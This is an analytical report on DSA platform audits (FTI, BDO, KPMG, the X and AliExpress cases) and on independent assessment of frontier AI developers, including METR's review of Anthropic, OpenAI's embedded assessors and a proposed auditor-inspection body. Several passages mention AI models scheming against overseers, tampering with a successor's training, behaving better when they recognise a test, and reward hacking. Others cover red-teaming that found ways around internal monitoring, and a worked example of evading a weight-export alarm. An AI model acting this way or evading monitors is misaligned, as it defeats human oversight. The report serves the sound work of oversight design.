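The consulting firm FTI's audit of X, formerly Twitter, was the most critical of the first audits. X published it as *Independent Audit Article 37 of Regulation (EU) 2022/2065* (2024). FTI reached conclusions on X's handling of systemic risk even though the Commission had been investigating it since December 2023.

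FTI did not set out its criteria explicitly, though readers can infer some of them from its reasons. To check whether X's terms and conditions were clear, for example, it ran readability tests and disclosed the benchmark it used. For the risk assessment, it expected X to analyse each of the factors listed in Article 34 and to produce evidence that it had. Albert (2025), in *What are DSA audits doing for systemic risk enforcement?*, describes several failings that FTI found:

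- X had not properly assessed how its recommender systems, content moderation, advertising and use of data affected systemic risks.
- X claimed to have a separate assessment of its data-related risks but did not produce it.
- X has a policy called "Freedom of Speech, Not Reach", under which it leaves more borderline posts up but shows them to fewer people. X counted this only as a way of reducing risk. FTI expected it to consider as well whether leaving the posts up created risk.

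FTI gave negative conclusions on Article 34(2), which covers those factors, and Article 35(1), which covers reducing the risks. It reached no conclusion on whether X had kept the supporting documents, because it could not verify that they existed. FTI's audit of X was the only one of the 19 first-round audits with a negative conclusion on either article.

Most of these findings concern missing analysis, so they do not show how dangerous X was. The finding about borderline posts goes beyond missing analysis, because FTI disagreed with X's judgement about its own policy. An auditor who only checked that X had listed its safeguards would have missed this problem.

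X refused to carry out FTI's recommendations on systemic risk. It argued that the Commission was still investigating, that the meaning of the duties was uncertain and that the Commission might contradict FTI. X then replaced FTI with the accounting firm BDO. BDO's report, published by X (2025), covers August 24, 2024 to June 30, 2025 and reaches no conclusion on the duties under investigation.

The Act allows a platform to change auditors. But X could have predicted BDO's approach, because BDO belongs to the European Contact Group, an industry coalition that had advised auditors to withhold many such conclusions.

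### How other auditors judged the same duties

The coalition reasons that the Commission may hold important evidence that the auditor has not seen. As a result, Facebook, Instagram, TikTok and AliExpress received no audit conclusions in the first round on their main duties under Articles 34 and 35. The table compares some of the results.

| Platform and year of report | Auditor | Conclusion on assessing and reducing systemic risk | Main reason or comment |
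|---|---|---|---|
| X, 2024 | FTI | Negative on Articles 34(2) and 35(1) | Missing analysis and evidence |
| Facebook, 2024 | EY | None | Commission investigation |
| TikTok, 2024 | KPMG | None | Commission investigation |
| Booking.com, 2024 | Deloitte | Positive with comments | Needed a clearer policy on when a new feature requires its own risk assessment |
| X, 2025 | BDO | None on duties under investigation | Commission investigation |

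Holznagel objects that Article 37 does not exempt duties under investigation, and that auditing them should be especially useful. This seems right, since auditors regularly give opinions on the accounts of companies that the SEC is investigating, and they can only judge the evidence available when they sign. EY also reported that Facebook had cooperated fully, so the platform was not holding back evidence. Fear of liability may be a better explanation, as Albert suggests, since a Commission decision could soon prove the auditor wrong.

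Auditors who did reach conclusions mostly checked procedures. At YouTube, EY inspected the criteria, thresholds and reasons behind the platform's risk scores, but its report does not make clear whether EY questioned the criteria or made its own judgement of the risks. EY also declined to give an opinion on "the design, operation, and monitoring of the algorithmic systems". KPMG and Deloitte included similar disclaimers in their reports on TikTok and LinkedIn. This exclusion is large because much of the danger on these platforms comes from what the algorithms recommend.

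Platforms had published only some of the third round of reports by December 1, 2026, according to *5 Things to Know About the Digital Services Act 2026 Risk Reports* (Scott and Jahangir, 2026). The latest round with nearly complete results is therefore the second, from late 2025. KPMG's *Analysis of the 2024/2025 Digital Services Act audit reports* (2026) covers 23 services. Auditors gave 19 a negative overall opinion. Stripchat, a pornography site, received a positive opinion, and Snapchat received a positive opinion with comments. Facebook and Instagram received no overall opinion.

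That looks harsh, but only 6% of the conclusions on individual duties were negative. The counts below follow from KPMG's percentages for systemic risk.

| Duty | Positive | Positive with comments | Negative | No conclusion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Identify and assess risks, Article 34(1) | 7 | 10 | 1 | 4 |
| Consider the factors that influence them, Article 34(2) | 9 | 8 | 1 | 4 |
| Reduce them, Article 35(1) | 7 | 10 | 2 | 4 |

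Across all duties, the share of negative conclusions fell from 11% in the first round to 6% in the second. KPMG, which audits some of these platforms, calls this a steady improvement. But its percentages leave out duties on which the auditor reached no conclusion, so withholding a conclusion can make the results look better. X's two negative conclusions on systemic risk disappeared from the figures this way, although nobody had established that X had fixed the problems.

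Auditors were also inconsistent in their overall opinions. BDO gave X a negative opinion because of the number of Commission investigations, even though by KPMG's count it had not failed X on any individual duty. EY faced the same problem with Facebook and Instagram and gave no overall opinion. Wikipedia went from having no negative conclusions to having the largest share of them, without changing auditors. Some of that change may be an artefact, because Wikipedia's auditor graded whole articles of the Act and KPMG applied each grade to every duty in the article.

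### Comparing audits with the Commission's findings

The clearest disagreement between an auditor and the Commission is over Stripchat. The site's second-round audit was positive and covered its duty to assess systemic risks. In March 2026 the Commission preliminarily found that Stripchat and three other pornography sites "did not diligently identify and assess" the risks to minors (Cyprus Mail, 2026). The Commission also thought the sites had paid too much attention to business concerns, such as reputational damage, and too little to the danger to children.

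Both judgements concern the duty in Article 34. The periods they cover should also largely match, because that duty applied to Stripchat only while it was on the Commission's list. The Commission added it in 2023 and removed it in 2025, according to *Stripchat urges EU court to annul 2023 DSA designation* (Brandstätter, 2025). The auditor and the Commission could still have examined different annual assessments, and the Commission's finding is not final. If the Commission confirms it, the only platform with a fully positive audit will have failed at the most basic part of managing systemic risk.

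FTI did better at Pornhub, another of the four sites, which it has rated non-compliant on protecting minors two years in a row. FTI rejected Pornhub's argument that checking every visitor's age would push people towards less safe sites and threaten adults' privacy. Its first negative rating came before the Commission's preliminary findings, so it wasn't simply following the regulator. The legal grounds match less closely than they do for Stripchat, because FTI was judging how Pornhub protected minors, while the Commission also criticised how Pornhub assessed the risk.

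KPMG gave no warning about systemic risk at AliExpress in the first round of audits, because it reached no conclusion on the subject while the Commission was investigating. In July 2026 the Commission fined AliExpress €550 million for failing to assess and reduce the risks from illegal products (Corder, 2026, *EU hits AliExpress with a record 550 million-euro fine*). The breach lasted until at least June 2025, and the Commission was already investigating these duties during KPMG's audit, so the breach and the audit very probably overlapped. AliExpress called the fine disproportionate.

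An auditor could have found some of what the Commission found. According to Ernicke, in *Digital Services Act*, AliExpress had estimated the extent of illegal products from a single measure that captured only part of its moderation. An auditor with full access could have compared that measure with the rest of the data. Lewis Silkin (2026) reports that sellers could also avoid product checks by listing goods in the wrong category. An auditor could have tested this by submitting a few such listings.

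Other fines don't allow a fair comparison. In December 2025, the Commission fined X €120 million for breaching transparency rules, so the fine can't be used to check FTI's conclusions on systemic risk. In May 2026, it fined the online marketplace Temu €200 million over its risk assessment, but Temu had not published an audit report by the end of 2025.

### The argument over benchmarks

Financial auditors compare a company's accounts with detailed accounting rules. The rules for platforms are much less detailed, and auditors often let the platform decide what they mean. EY's agreement with Meta, Facebook's owner, excluded "opinions of legal interpretation", and EY's report made Meta responsible for defining ambiguous terms. For example, the Act requires platforms to suspend users who "frequently" post plainly illegal content. Facebook's own threshold started at seven violations in a year,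 which led to a 24-hour block. EY used such definitions from management as audit criteria. Holznagel found no case in which EY told Facebook that its interpretation was inadequate.

Auditors reply that the law is unclear. KPMG attributes the many "positive with comments" conclusions on systemic risk to the breadth and subjectivity of the duties, and says auditors need more guidance. The law firm Slaughter and May also considers the risk-assessment duties vaguely defined.

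Holznagel answers that auditors cannot judge whether a platform complies with the law without deciding what the law requires. He accepts that they would sometimes disagree, as courts do, and thinks the disagreement would help settle what the duties mean. Auditors are right that the duties are vague, and an auditor who takes a strict view may lose the client, as FTI did. But an auditor who adopts the platform's definition is still choosing an interpretation, the one the client prefers.

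The argument that auditors lack benchmarks is also getting weaker. In July 2025 the Commission published guidelines on protecting minors, and most platforms compared themselves with these in their 2026 reports. The Temu decision gives auditors further guidance on what the Commission expects of a risk assessment. According to Politis' *EU Fines Temu €200 Million Over Dangerous Products and Failed Safety Checks*, the Commission criticised Temu's assessment for lacking specific detail and solid evidence, and for not properly considering how recommendations and influencers could spread illegal products. An auditor could use each of these points as a criterion.

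### Who checks these auditors

No regulator appears to inspect these audits routinely. The Commission can consider the results when supervising platforms, according to EUR-Lex, but this is different from inspecting an auditor's file. As of December 2025, the Commission had not said whether auditors may withhold conclusions on duties it is investigating.

Financial regulators inspect some of the same firms' audits of company accounts. Albert notes that the UK regulator fined BDO £6.5 million in November 2025 for faking audit evidence over several years. The case did not involve X, and no regulator has a comparable duty to look for fabricated evidence in BDO's audit of X.

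The public reports are a poor substitute for inspection. Researchers have found it hard to tell from them what methods and evidence auditors used. When FTI and BDO treated X so differently, nobody with access to both firms' audit files was responsible for deciding whether either firm was wrong.

The European Commission has used a different arrangement for promises that AliExpress made to improve its systems. An independent "monitoring trustee" reviews the company's progress and reports directly to the Commission. A trustee can still be wrong, but the platform cannot respond to a critical report by hiring a more lenient auditor.

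### Whether naming systemic risk was enough

Under the DSA, a platform's auditor cannot excuse box-checking by saying that harm to the public is outside the scope of the audit. But box-checking continued. Most auditors treated the question of harm as a familiar one about procedures, and some avoided answering it when the Commission was also asking it.

In the first round of audits, the auditors of AliExpress, Booking.com and Google Search recommended clearer policies for deciding when a new feature needs its own risk assessment. In these recommendations, they did not identify any feature that should already have had one. A platform could adopt the policy, train its staff and satisfy the auditor without reconsidering anything it had launched.

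Outside researchers have seen little improvement in the risk assessments themselves. EPD's *The Digital Services Act*, written with the Civil Liberties Union for Europe, found no meaningful change between the first two published sets in how platforms described and addressed threats to elections and civic debate. EDRi's *Five lessons from three years of risk assessments* (2026) concluded that the assessments were unlikely to provide meaningful accountability in their current form. Both come from groups that campaign for stronger safeguards, and EPD looked at only one kind of risk. Still, auditors' conclusions became more favourable over roughly the same period, perhaps partly because platforms became better at documenting their procedures.

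Auditors can judge substance when a duty is more specific. In the second round, one auditor failed a platform under the Act's separate ban on manipulative design, citing its endless scrolling and time-limited offers. FTI's work at Pornhub suggests that the choice of auditor also matters, since FTI's first negative rating there was for an audit year that was mostly over before the Commission issued its guidelines on minors.

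The Commission has begun evaluating the Act and asked for evidence on December 4, 2026. It could fix the most obvious gap, without naming any new risks, by telling auditors that an investigation does not excuse them from reaching a conclusion. It could also require that when a platform replaces a critical auditor, the new auditor follow up every negative finding. Under that rule, BDO would have had to establish whether X had ever produced the missing assessment of its data-related risks.

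## Outside assessment of frontier AI developers today

The people who assess the leading AI developers mostly see what the developers agree to show them, whereas the auditor of a large European platform has a legal right to the platform's data. In autumn 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI each announced that outside assessors would work inside the company. These arrangements are voluntary, but Illinois will require independent audits of the largest developers from 2028.

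### Why assessors moved inside

Until recently, outside evaluators usually tested a model shortly before its release. OpenAI has supported such tests since GPT-4. For GPT-5, outside groups tested whether the model would scheme against its overseers, hack computers or help plan laboratory work.

Apollo Research, which studies whether AI models deceive their developers, argues in *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) that testing the finished model comes too late. A model can do serious damage while only the developer's staff are using it, for example by tampering with the training of its successor. The risk also depends on the company's procedures, such as whether its monitoring covers every use of the model. And a model that recognises a test may behave better than it otherwise would. Apollo's example is an attack by OpenAI's AI agents on Hugging Face,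 which hosts AI models. The problem arose too early in development for a test of the finished model to have caught it.

In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, promised outside evaluators "ongoing, employee-like access". Sam Altman made a similar promise for OpenAI. Both companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, whose signatories pledged to work with independent auditors or evaluators.

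### METR's work at Anthropic

Anthropic chose METR, a nonprofit that tests frontier models, as an outside evaluator. According to Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), published on October 15, a METR team now has employee-like access. The company compares the team's members to the examiners whom regulators station inside banks. Anthropic cannot veto the team's reports but can require narrow redactions. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that the team has six people, who use Anthropic's equipment and workspace. Anthropic's other evaluators, including the consulting firm Accenture, get less access and have more limited rights to publish.

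METR published two reports on Anthropic on November 5. They are not a full test of this arrangement, because Anthropic announced the new access about nine weeks into the eleven-week project (August 12 to October 29). METR used the equivalent of two and a half full-time staff, held about 15 interviews and reviewed data on benchmark scores, computing power, headcount and the use of AI, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026).

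METR got more access than it had expected, but Anthropic could refuse individual requests. Brinsa (2026) notes in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* that METR neither asked for nor received a chance to try the unreleased models. METR worked from Anthropic's records and staff explanations, much as a PCAOB inspector works from an audit firm's file, so it might not have discovered an incorrect benchmark score.

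### The August risk report

In the public version of its August 2026 risk report, Anthropic wrote that AI had sped up its research considerably, but by less than a factor of two. METR could compare this with a private version of the report. According to Brinsa, Anthropic's central estimate in the private version was just below two. The company thought this estimate was more likely to be too high than too low, but that the true figure could plausibly exceed two.

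In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the models Anthropic had on July 15 posed a low risk of catastrophe, but thought they had plausibly already crossed the company's early warning threshold. METR also concluded that the public version of the report understated the acceleration. From figures in the private version, it calculated that one of Anthropic's main indicators implied a speed-up of 1.97, and it thought "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

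METR also published its own estimate for October in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). It judged that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, though 1.3 or 3 times would not have surprised it. The main benchmark analysis gave 1.9 times, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable assumptions gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9, so the choice of method mattered at least as much as the measurement error.

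METR guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of the speed-up. On these figures, without AI Anthropic would be improving its models at about 1.2 times its old pace, so AI was making it about 1.7 times as fast (2 ÷ 1.2), or somewhat more if AI was already helping before October 2025. Anthropic's public sentence may therefore have been literally true. METR's criticism is still fair, because someone who read only that sentence would not have known how close the judgment was or how unsure the company was.

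This is good evidence that access can improve an assessment, since nobody could have spotted the difference in wording from the public report alone. METR had also criticised Anthropic before. In May, METR (2026) reviewed the company's February risk report and found that it did not adequately support its conclusion about automated research. Anthropic had relied partly on a survey of its staff, and METR objected to the sample size, the framing and the lack of detail in the questions, whereas a reviewer who only checked boxes would have confirmed that the survey took place.

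On November 10, five days after METR's reports came out, Anthropic disclosed in an amended securities filing that it had met its policy's threshold for AI-accelerated progress. It based this conclusion on what it expected from future models rather than what it had observed from current ones. METR's review may have influenced the decision, but Anthropic already knew what was in its own private report.

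### The evidence readers could not see

METR could publish its broadest conclusions about risk, but it reports that Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic had the right to redact any non-public information from these reports. That goes beyond the "narrow" redactions it described in October.

Anthropic's reason for the redactions was that the details could help other developers speed up. According to Brinsa, Sam McCandlish, a co-founder who oversees the company's safety policy, accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check but defended them as protecting commercially sensitive information. Anthropic's argument has some force, because if faster AI research is the danger, publishing instructions for it could add to the risk. But the redactions also protect Anthropic's lead over its competitors, and the company decides what to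 remove. Readers cannot tell how much of the redacted material would have helped other developers.

METR could disclose that Anthropic had made redactions and whether its findings depended on them, and it published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. This is better than King & Spalding's recommendation for PCAOB reports, under which the SEC would order the removal of any reference to a redaction. Still, METR admitted that readers had to rely on its judgement "much more than would be ideal". Investors reading a clean audit opinion must rely on the auditor in a similar way, but they know a regulator might inspect the auditor's file.

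### Whether METR is independent enough

Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, argues that METR is too small and too close to Anthropic, and that Anthropic can take away any authority METR has. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works from a research centre that also hosts some of those employees. Gyges thinks an accountant with similar ties would probably have to withdraw from the audit.

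METR's published criticisms of Anthropic are evidence that friendship has not silenced it. But METR also agreed that the immediate risk was low, so Anthropic could accept the criticisms without giving up a model. A finding that Anthropic should stop training or using its best model would be a harder test of METR's independence. Anthropic could then end METR's access, and the embarrassment of doing so might not deter it if the commercial stakes were high.

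METR took no payment from Anthropic for the assessment, but it accepted free tokens, the units in which companies measure use of their models, and used them mostly for data analysis. It has other funding, and raised commitments of about $71 million in the six months to August 2026, according to METR's *Updates*. That makes it less dependent on any one developer's fees than an audit firm is, but it could not do this kind of work without access from developers.

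Accenture's position is closer to a conventional auditor's, because Anthropic pays it. *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Anthropic thinks pooled or government funding would be better. Each company expects to invest at least $1 billion over five years in building up this kind of evaluation, according to Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026). Accenture also makes money by helping businesses deploy AI, and it could lose some of that work if a finding alarmed those businesses. It was once the consulting arm of Arthur Andersen, but separated from the firm before Enron collapsed.

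Anthropic could also give its managers a smaller role in choosing reviewers. Its Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body meant to hold the company to its mission, had the authority to request an outside review of the August report, but had not done so when the AI writer Zvi Mowshowitz discussed the report in *Anthropic Risk Report*.

### OpenAI's four assessors

OpenAI announced its programme on November 16 in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. Each of the four assessors has an agreed scope:

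- Apollo Research is sending six people for four months. They will examine whether training encourages models to subvert human control, whether tests can provoke such behaviour, whether it has happened during internal use, and whether a model's reasoning would give it away.
- METR will look for misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run so far, a stage of training in which the model learns from rewards. OpenAI has also preliminarily agreed to let METR test its monitoring of AI agents.
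- Transluce, a nonprofit research lab, will spend six weeks reviewing OpenAI's tests for deception, manipulation and reward hacking (earning a high score by cheating).
- Goodfire, a company that studies the internal workings of models, will help monitor and debug training.

Goodfire least resembles an outside assessor. Its main audience is OpenAI's researchers, and Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, thinks the arrangement looks much like contract work. He cites a report that OpenAI had considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion. OpenAI's protocols do cover conflict-of-interest disclosures and cooling-off periods. Such safeguards would have been useful when Brian Sweet moved from the PCAOB to KPMG.

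METR's tests of monitoring systems are probably the hardest assessments to satisfy with paperwork. In an earlier exercise, one METR employee and one from Redwood Research, another AI safety group, spent three weeks attacking OpenAI's internal monitoring system and found several new weaknesses. A METR employee had done the same at Anthropic in March. Someone who only reviewed documents might have confirmed that both companies had monitoring systems without learning how to get past them.

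Transluce has published the terms of its access in unusual detail in *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*. It states that this access is not comparable to an employee's. From early December, its staff can use a handful of models, including at least one that OpenAI has not released, and read the models' raw reasoning. OpenAI must approve each staff member and decides whether to grant further access. Transluce will report publicly what it asked for and what OpenAI refused.

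The most serious restriction is that Transluce cannot publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally. If Transluce found that OpenAI's tests catch deception in a released model but miss it in a newer internal one, its public report could describe only the first result. Yet the main argument for putting assessors inside the company was that some of the worst dangers arise before release.

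Transluce will give its full findings to the Safety and Security Committee, an independent committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, and can also take disputes to it. The committee could act on a problem the public never hears about, but outsiders could not judge whether it had acted well.

OpenAI can ask any of the assessors to redact confidential information or delay publication. A delay can be sensible if the assessor has found an exploitable security weakness. But models are improving quickly, so a delayed finding could be out of date by the time anyone else reads it.

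### Talking to staff

The sharpest criticism of OpenAI's programme is that assessors have limited contact with its employees. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety group Nightingale, told NPR that only two of the assessors seemed able to talk to employees, and that none could read the company's internal Slack messages. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports that if an employee who is not on an approved list contacts Apollo's team, the team must involve OpenAI before discussing anything of substance. OpenAI replied that assessors can ask to speak to other employees, that no standards exist yet for such programmes, and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time.

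Apollo also cannot publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo establishes it independently. If an engineer mentioned that someone had switched off a monitoring system for a week, Apollo could look for the gap in the logs or ask OpenAI to confirm it. If OpenAI declined, Apollo could report the refusal and explain how the refusal limited its conclusions, but could not repeat the engineer's claim.

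The rule is defensible because employees can be mistaken and an assessor should not publish gossip, but it works best when the records are complete. KPMG's leaders learned of the leaked inspection lists because a partner became suspicious and spoke up. An outsider who relied on official statements would probably not have found out about them.

OpenAI's dismissal of three safety researchers in October makes this more sensitive. The company accused Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni of a "breach of trust", saying they had broken its rules on handling sensitive information. They dispute this. Korbak said that he was told the problem was how he had communicated with METR, and that talking to METR was part of his job. OpenAI told the Associated Press that the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out". The public evidence does not settle who is right. Either way, employees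 who have seen colleagues lose their jobs in a dispute over contact with an assessor may hesitate to volunteer concerns. A list of approved contacts could make clear to those on it what they may do, but it gives everyone else another reason to stay quiet.

### How the two arrangements compare

The arrangements are new, and some terms differ among OpenAI's assessors. The table shows the main differences from METR's work at Anthropic.

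| | METR at Anthropic | Assessors at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Who chooses the scope | METR controlled its methods and conclusions; Anthropic could refuse requests | Agreed with OpenAI for each assessor, which decides on further access at least for Transluce |
| Who pays | METR took no payment for the November reports but accepted free tokens | Transluce takes no payment; OpenAI covers its computing costs |
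| What assessors see | Internal data and interviews for the November reports; employee-like access for the six-person team | Selected models, training records and tests |
| Who can publish | METR, subject to redactions but not a veto | The assessors, subject to redactions and requested delays; Transluce cannot publish on internal-only models |
| Who can end access | Anthropic, since access is voluntary | Apollo's and Transluce's pilots end after a fixed time unless OpenAI agrees to more |

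Anthropic's arrangement is stronger on paper, mainly because METR's access is broader and has no announced end date. OpenAI's also has some advantages, since four assessors with different specialities may notice different problems, and Transluce's right to publish OpenAI's refusals gives the company a reason not to refuse.

Both developers choose their own assessors, and no regulator inspects the assessors' work. The closest thing to a common standard is AEF-1, a set of minimum operating conditions from the AI Evaluator Forum. Transluce will use it to describe the conditions it worked under. This would help readers decide how much to trust the findings, but nobody with the same access would check Transluce's analysis.

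### What the law will require

Illinois's SB 315, signed in July 2026, is the first state law to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster. The law takes effect at the start of 2027 and the audits begin in 2028, so no developer has yet been audited under it.

Whether a developer with a weak safety framework could pass such an audit depends on the standard the auditor uses. Developers write these frameworks themselves. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, for example, describes how the company assesses and reduces risks from cyberattacks, dangerous weapons, manipulation and loss of control. OpenAI designed it to meet "the baseline legal requirements" of several laws, including California's.

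Suppose a developer called Tarn promises that two employees will spend a day asking each new model for help in making a pathogen, and that it will delay release only if both find the help "substantial". Only one does, so Tarn releases the model. Its competitor, Wray, promises a month of testing by 30 specialists, but four drop out and it releases its model after testing by the other 26. An auditor who checked only whether each developer had followed its own framework would pass Tarn and fail Wray, even though Wray's testing was far better.

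An audit of this kind would still have some value, because the auditor could establish that the tests took place before release and that nobody had invented the results. That assurance would have been useful to BF Borgers's clients and their investors. But the audit would also give developers a reason to promise less. If the auditor let Tarn decide what "substantial" meant, as EY let Facebook define "frequently", even the promise Tarn had made would mean little.

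To catch Tarn, the auditor would have to judge whether the framework was good enough as well as whether the company had followed it. METR did something similar when it asked whether Anthropic's evidence supported its conclusions. This takes much more work than checking compliance alone. METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic took about 28 person-weeks, most of them spent on one question, how fast AI was accelerating research. An audit that went as deeply into biological weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control could easily take several times as long, and few people have the expertise to do it. A developer that chose and paid its own auditor could also look for one that read the duty narrowly.

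The other main laws rely less on auditors. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, makes large developers publish a framework and allows fines of up to $1 million for breaking it. Developers must describe how they use outside assessors, but the law does not require an independent audit. Much of the standard is the developer's own promises, which was also the weakness of the audit that Tarn passed. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on January 1, 2027, also requires published frameworks, and developers must report critical safety incidents within 72 hours. It does not require an independent audit either.

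The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI comes closer to requiring an outside judgement of the model itself. Developers who sign this voluntary code commit to having qualified independent evaluators test their riskiest models. They can skip this if the model is similar to one already shown to be safe enough, or if they search for a qualified evaluator and cannot find one. The second exception is understandable while there are so few evaluators, but it can excuse a developer from outside testing altogether. The European Commission can also evaluate a model itself or appoint independent experts to do it, in which case the developer does not choose the evaluator.

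## Designing an inspection body for frontier AI auditors

Six companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, have agreed to hire outside safety auditors by December 31, 2026, as Stan (2026) reports in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*. The accord is nonbinding, according to a Semafor article quoted in Political Wire's *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines* (2026). No regulator is responsible for inspecting these auditors' work.

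Miles Brundage, who used to work at OpenAI, co-founded AVERI, a think tank that promotes independent audits of frontier AI. In *The Launch of AVERI*, he warned that growing demand could lead auditors to produce "low-grade audits to meet unrealistic deadlines".

### The proposal for an "auditor of auditors"

In January 2026, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, proposed a nonprofit modelled on the PCAOB. It would have these jobs:

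- set minimum standards for auditors, with a government giving final approval
- accredit auditors who have the necessary skills
- inspect audits and investigate failures
- fine auditors, withdraw their accreditation or refer serious cases to the authorities
- track the market for audits and publish its findings

A nonprofit could pay more than a government agency, which would help it compete with AI companies for experts. It would still answer to the public, because a government would have to approve its standards, much as the SEC approves the PCAOB's.

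The paper recommends funding the body from several sources and including many people from outside the AI and auditing industries on its board, to make it harder to capture. More than one government could appoint and remove board members, which might also make the standards credible abroad.

The power to withdraw accreditation would mean little while audits are voluntary, since a developer could hire an unaccredited auditor. A law such as Illinois's SB 315 could change that by requiring developers to use accredited auditors. The new body might also gain leverage from legal protection for auditors, who are usually far smaller than the developers they audit and may fear a lawsuit over a critical report. Brundage and colleagues suggest protecting auditors who act in good faith, but only if they follow established best practices, which the new body could define.

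The proposal covers four kinds of risk: deliberate misuse, unintended behaviour by AI systems, information security failures, and social harms such as emotional dependence on AI. It mostly leaves out slower changes to society, such as people losing skills because they rely on AI. An auditor could therefore pass inspection without considering some forms of systemic risk.

Some of the paper's co-authors work at METR, Apollo Research and Transluce, which the new body would presumably inspect. Their experience is valuable, but their jobs there are a reason to have people from elsewhere write the final rules.

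### Four levels of assurance

A developer can call both a three-week test and a three-year investigation "an independent audit". Brundage and colleagues therefore define four AI Assurance Levels (AALs), which indicate how much confidence an audit justifies. They also estimate costs, but describe these estimates as very uncertain.

| Level | Typical length and cost | What the auditor can examine | What it can still miss | When it might be feasible, as of January 2026 |
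|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | Weeks to a few months; $300,000–$600,000 | One system, tested mostly from outside, and some internal information | Gaps between documents and practice; deliberate concealment | Already feasible |
| AAL-2, moderate | Months; $1 million or more | Parts of the inner workings of key systems, safety records and staff in several departments | Problems in areas not sampled; sophisticated fraud | Early to mid-2026 |
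| AAL-3, high | Several years; several million dollars a year | All models, and any process or decision | Collusion, or tampering with the monitoring itself | Possibly early 2027 |
| AAL-4, very high | Continuous; several million dollars a year | Everything in AAL-3, plus tamper-evident records and surprise inspections | Methods of evasion that nobody has thought of | Possibly late 2027 |

The dates for the two highest levels were based on the assumption that large investments would begin soon. The paper recommends AAL-1 as the minimum for all frontier developers and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the leading ones.

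AAL-1 is feasible now. The paper counts METR's 2025 review of an Anthropic report on sabotage risk among the first audits at this level. AAL-2 seems achievable, since METR's 11-week project at Anthropic came fairly close to it, although Anthropic could refuse METR's requests. AAL-3 would require auditors to have the authority to examine anything and to be paid by someone other than the developer. Neither Anthropic nor OpenAI has announced an arrangement that meets both conditions. AAL-4 also depends on technology that developers have not yet proven at full scale.

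An inspector would judge an auditor's work against the assurance level the auditor claimed. At AAL-1, the auditor can accept many of the developer's statements without testing them, as long as the report makes this clear. At AAL-2, it should base its conclusions mainly on evidence it gathered itself, so accepting the same statements untested would be a deficiency.

### One inspection, step by step

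Model weights are the numbers that a model learns in training. A thief who copies them can run the model without the developer's safeguards. Suppose Wray, the imaginary developer with 30 specialist testers, claims that no single employee could copy its frontier models' weights out of the company. Its auditor, Pell, accepted this claim in an AAL-2 audit, and an inspector is now checking Pell's work.

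| What the inspector checks | What the inspector finds | Kind of error this can catch |
|---|---|---|
| Scope | Pell examined the servers that run Wray's public model, but not the research servers that hold its newest ones | A sound conclusion about the wrong systems |
| File | The workpapers contain Wray's rule that two people must approve every export of weights, but no test of the rule | A conclusion without enough evidence |
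| Interviews | A Wray engineer mentions an emergency account that skips the second approval | A gap between policy and practice |
| Access | Wray refused to give Pell the research servers' logs, and Pell's report does not mention the refusal | An undisclosed limit on the audit |
| Omitted evidence | Wray's list of security incidents includes a contractor who copied weights to a laptop, but Pell never saw the list | Selective disclosure by the developer |
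| Re-performance | Pell recorded that an alarm stopped a trial export, but no alarm sounds when the inspector repeats the trial | A mistaken, outdated or invented test result |
| Quality control | Pell assigns second reviewers with no security training to all its security audits | A firm-wide defect at the auditor |

A PCAOB inspector, limited to Pell's file and staff, could not have done all of this, but might still have found the problems with scope, evidence, access and quality control. The AI audit inspector found the emergency account, the missing incident and the silent alarm because it could question Wray's staff, read Wray's records and use its systems. An inspection body for AI auditors would need a legal right to do the same. Without that right, re-performance would depend on the developer's goodwill.

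Even with that right, the inspector may not find everything the developer left out. Suppose Wray keeps 40 copies of its weights in different places and protects four of them badly. Pell tested five copies that Wray had chosen, and all were secure. If the inspector tests ten at random, the chance of including at least one bad copy is about 70%. Testing 20 would raise it to about 95%. But if Wray left a copy off the list, the inspector can't find it by sampling from the list.

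Brundage and colleagues consider this problem of completeness one of the main obstacles to the higher assurance levels, since an employee might carry weights out on a USB stick. They suggest paying whistleblowers for information about serious omissions. They also suggest accounting for how a developer used its computing hardware, which could reveal models it never told the auditor about.

When re-performing Pell's test, the inspector should first repeat it exactly, but with a harmless file of the same size instead of real weights. If the alarm stays silent, Pell may have invented the result, or Wray may have changed the alarm's settings since the audit. The inspector should be able to tell which from Wray's alarm log for the day of the original test. If Pell recorded the settings at the time, the inspector can also see what has changed.

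A repeatable test can still be a bad one. Suppose the weights take up 1,000 gigabytes and an alarm sounds when anyone sends out more than 50 gigabytes in a day. Pell tried to send the whole file at once, and the alarm worked. An inspector who repeated the test would get the same result, but a thief could send 40 gigabytes a day and have all the weights in 25 days without setting off the alarm. The inspector therefore also has to design some new tests. If those attempts to steal the weights fail too, that is still only weak evidence that a foreign intelligence agency would fail.

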